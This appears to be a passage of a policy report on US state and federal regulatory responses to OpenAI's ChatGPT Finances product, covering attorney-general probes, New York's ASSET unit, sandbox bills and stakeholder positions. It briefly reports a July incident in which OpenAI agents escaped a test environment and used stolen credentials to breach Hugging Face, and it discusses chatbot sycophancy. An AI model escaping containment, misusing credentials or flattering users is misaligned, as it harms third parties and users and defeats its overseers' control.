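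The subpoena OpenAI received on 12 June, four weeks after the launch, is the most serious state action against the company that could affect Finances, though it isn't about Finances. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general are involved. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) sets the investigation in the context of complaints that ChatGPT had encouraged people who were considering suicide or crime. OpenAI said it would respond constructively and pointed to its protections for children and for people in difficulty.

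The list of documents goes beyond those complaints to cover advertising, the handling of consumer data, activities involving older people, and "model sycophancy", according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could cost users money, for instance if someone who is sure that her employer's shares will double asks whether to buy more.

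So the states may obtain documents about Finances without having asked about the product by name, and they could use those documents in a consumer protection case. But Finances hadn't yet reached the plans that carry ads, so documents from that period would show little about how OpenAI handles bank data and advertising together.

In September, a group of 26 attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about dangerous AI agents, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). They were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They warned in the letter that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", but didn't discuss financial advice.

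The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists the coalition's demands for any federal law, including expert oversight of safety tests, public findings after serious incidents, no override of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal rules. The last two would preserve most of the ways a state could now act over Finances. In December 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Ordinary consumer protection law is harder for the task force to challenge than a statute written for AI, because it applies to chatbots in the same way as to other products and services.

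On 17 November James announced an AI enforcement unit called ASSET, the local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit will cover digital scams, data security and privacy, and from 1 January 2027 will lead enforcement of a state law on the most advanced AI models. That law requires developers to disclose their safety measures and report serious incidents, which wouldn't normally include bad pension advice. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will run the unit and is still hiring.

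The unit's place in the attorney general's office may matter more than its list of priorities, because that office, not NYDFS, registers state-regulated investment advisers in New York. If OpenAI is an adviser and doesn't qualify to register with the SEC, James's office is one of the state regulators that could say so, and it will now have AI specialists to help. Since February 2026, a new state law has also let James pursue unfair and abusive business practices, while the main older statute covered only deceptive ones. James hasn't said that the office will look at financial advice from chatbots.

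New York's consumer protection officials recommend that people keep personal records out of chatbot prompts and check each service's privacy settings, according to *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026). Anyone who strictly followed the advice about personal records couldn't use Finances. That advice also doesn't help someone who has already decided to get advice from ChatGPT choose between linking an account and pasting in a statement.

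### Congress

In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chair Paul Atkins for the agency's view of brokerage services and investment advice that people get through AI agents. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, they were worried about agents trading on retail brokerage platforms, and raised "the accountability of AI developers" as well as the duties of brokers. Developer accountability is also an issue for Finances. A broker that lets an agent trade has a license and a regulator, while the developer of the model that chose the trade may have neither. But the Democrats were in the minority, so they could not compel the SEC to answer.

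The main bill on AI in finance, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would loosen the rules. It would let regulated firms test AI products in a "sandbox", where an agency agrees not to enforce certain rules during an approved trial. OpenAI could find this awkward to use, because a company has to identify the rules it wants relief from and OpenAI says it isn't an investment adviser. PortfolioPilot, which has registered as one, could apply without that problem.

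The Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, including the sandbox bill and the two privacy bills that would affect bank data, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Senate will also make new committee appointments. Its Banking Committee oversees the SEC and the CFPB and questions nominees to lead them, and its chair has a large say in which companies testify. A hearing could be useful quite quickly, because an OpenAI executive would have to say in public whether the company thinks a recommendation to sell half of a linked portfolio is investment advice. Senators could ask a nominee to run the SEC the same question. But the committee couldn't order either agency to bring a case, and a new law would still need House approval and, in practice, the president's signature.

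### What the advocates want

Consumer groups have said more about financial data and AI in general than about chatbots' advice. Americans for Financial Reform's *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation* (2025) set out the objections of 64 groups to the sandbox bill, five months before Finances launched. The groups argued that the bill would let financial firms that use AI ignore the law, and would lead to lending discrimination and other harm to consumers. They want the existing rules to keep applying.

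Supporters of a sandbox reply that regulators can't write sensible rules for products they have never seen in use, and that a firm would have to show how else it would protect people. This argument has some merit. A trial could, for example, test a better version of the rule that stops a robo-adviser's employees from correcting its advice. But regulators can learn from a trial only if the company has to report its errors. ChatGPT already gives financial advice on a very large scale, and the only results the public has seen are two benchmark scores.

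The National Consumer Law Center and Consumer Reports have focused on privacy and access to data. Banks and data companies respond that more consent screens and limits make useful products worse. Neither group's proposals would have corrected the savings estimate in OpenAI's demonstration, because the problem was with the advice rather than with privacy or data access.

Andrew Lo has called for a fiduciary duty backed by liability, which would address the advice itself. Congress could limit that liability to errors a company can test for, so that chatbots don't stop answering questions about money.

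### What the advisers want

Human advisers have an obvious stake in this debate, but that doesn't make them wrong. Following Shannon Reid's warning against giving ChatGPT bank details would protect people's privacy, but it wouldn't help someone who would otherwise get no advice.

The Financial Planning Association, a professional body, has campaigned since 2022 to legally restrict the title "financial planner" to people who meet set standards. The change would hardly affect OpenAI, which doesn't call ChatGPT a planner. It might even help the company a little by encouraging courts and customers to think the title is what counts.

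Advisers would gain more from a rule that anyone who does the same work must register. PortfolioPilot says the law already requires this. OpenAI could rightly object that registration would bring paperwork without giving users any right to damages, but human advisers have to register under the same flawed system.

The Investment Adviser Association, which represents advisory firms, opposed the SEC's 2023 proposal for stricter conflict-of-interest rules for software. Its objection was understandable, since its members would have had to comply while OpenAI argued that the rule didn't apply to it. The SEC later dropped the proposal.

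### Banks and AI companies

Banks mainly want control over who gets customer data, and payment for supplying it. Asrow's concerns about agents give them a further reason to want that control. If New York holds the regulated company responsible when an agent makes a mistake, banks could face many refund claims over purchases customers say they never approved. Ashurst Perkins Coie advises firms to specify in their customer agreements who is responsible for an agent's actions. Banks will presumably try to assign that responsibility to the customer or the AI company.

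A bank shouldn't have to pay because ChatGPT misunderstood an instruction. But the customer is even less able than the bank to check OpenAI's software, and she can't negotiate the terms. A rule that made the bank refund her first and then recover the money from OpenAI would protect her without leaving the bank with the loss, as long as a contract or the law gave the bank a claim against OpenAI. This matters far more for Wallet than for Finances, where the user makes every payment herself.

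The AI companies have set some limits on themselves. OpenAI keeps Finances read-only, and Anthropic also rules out ads in its own product. Unlike the public proposals, these limits took effect immediately and didn't require an agency to act. But companies can also change limits they set themselves, as OpenAI did this spring when it relaxed its rules on financial ads.
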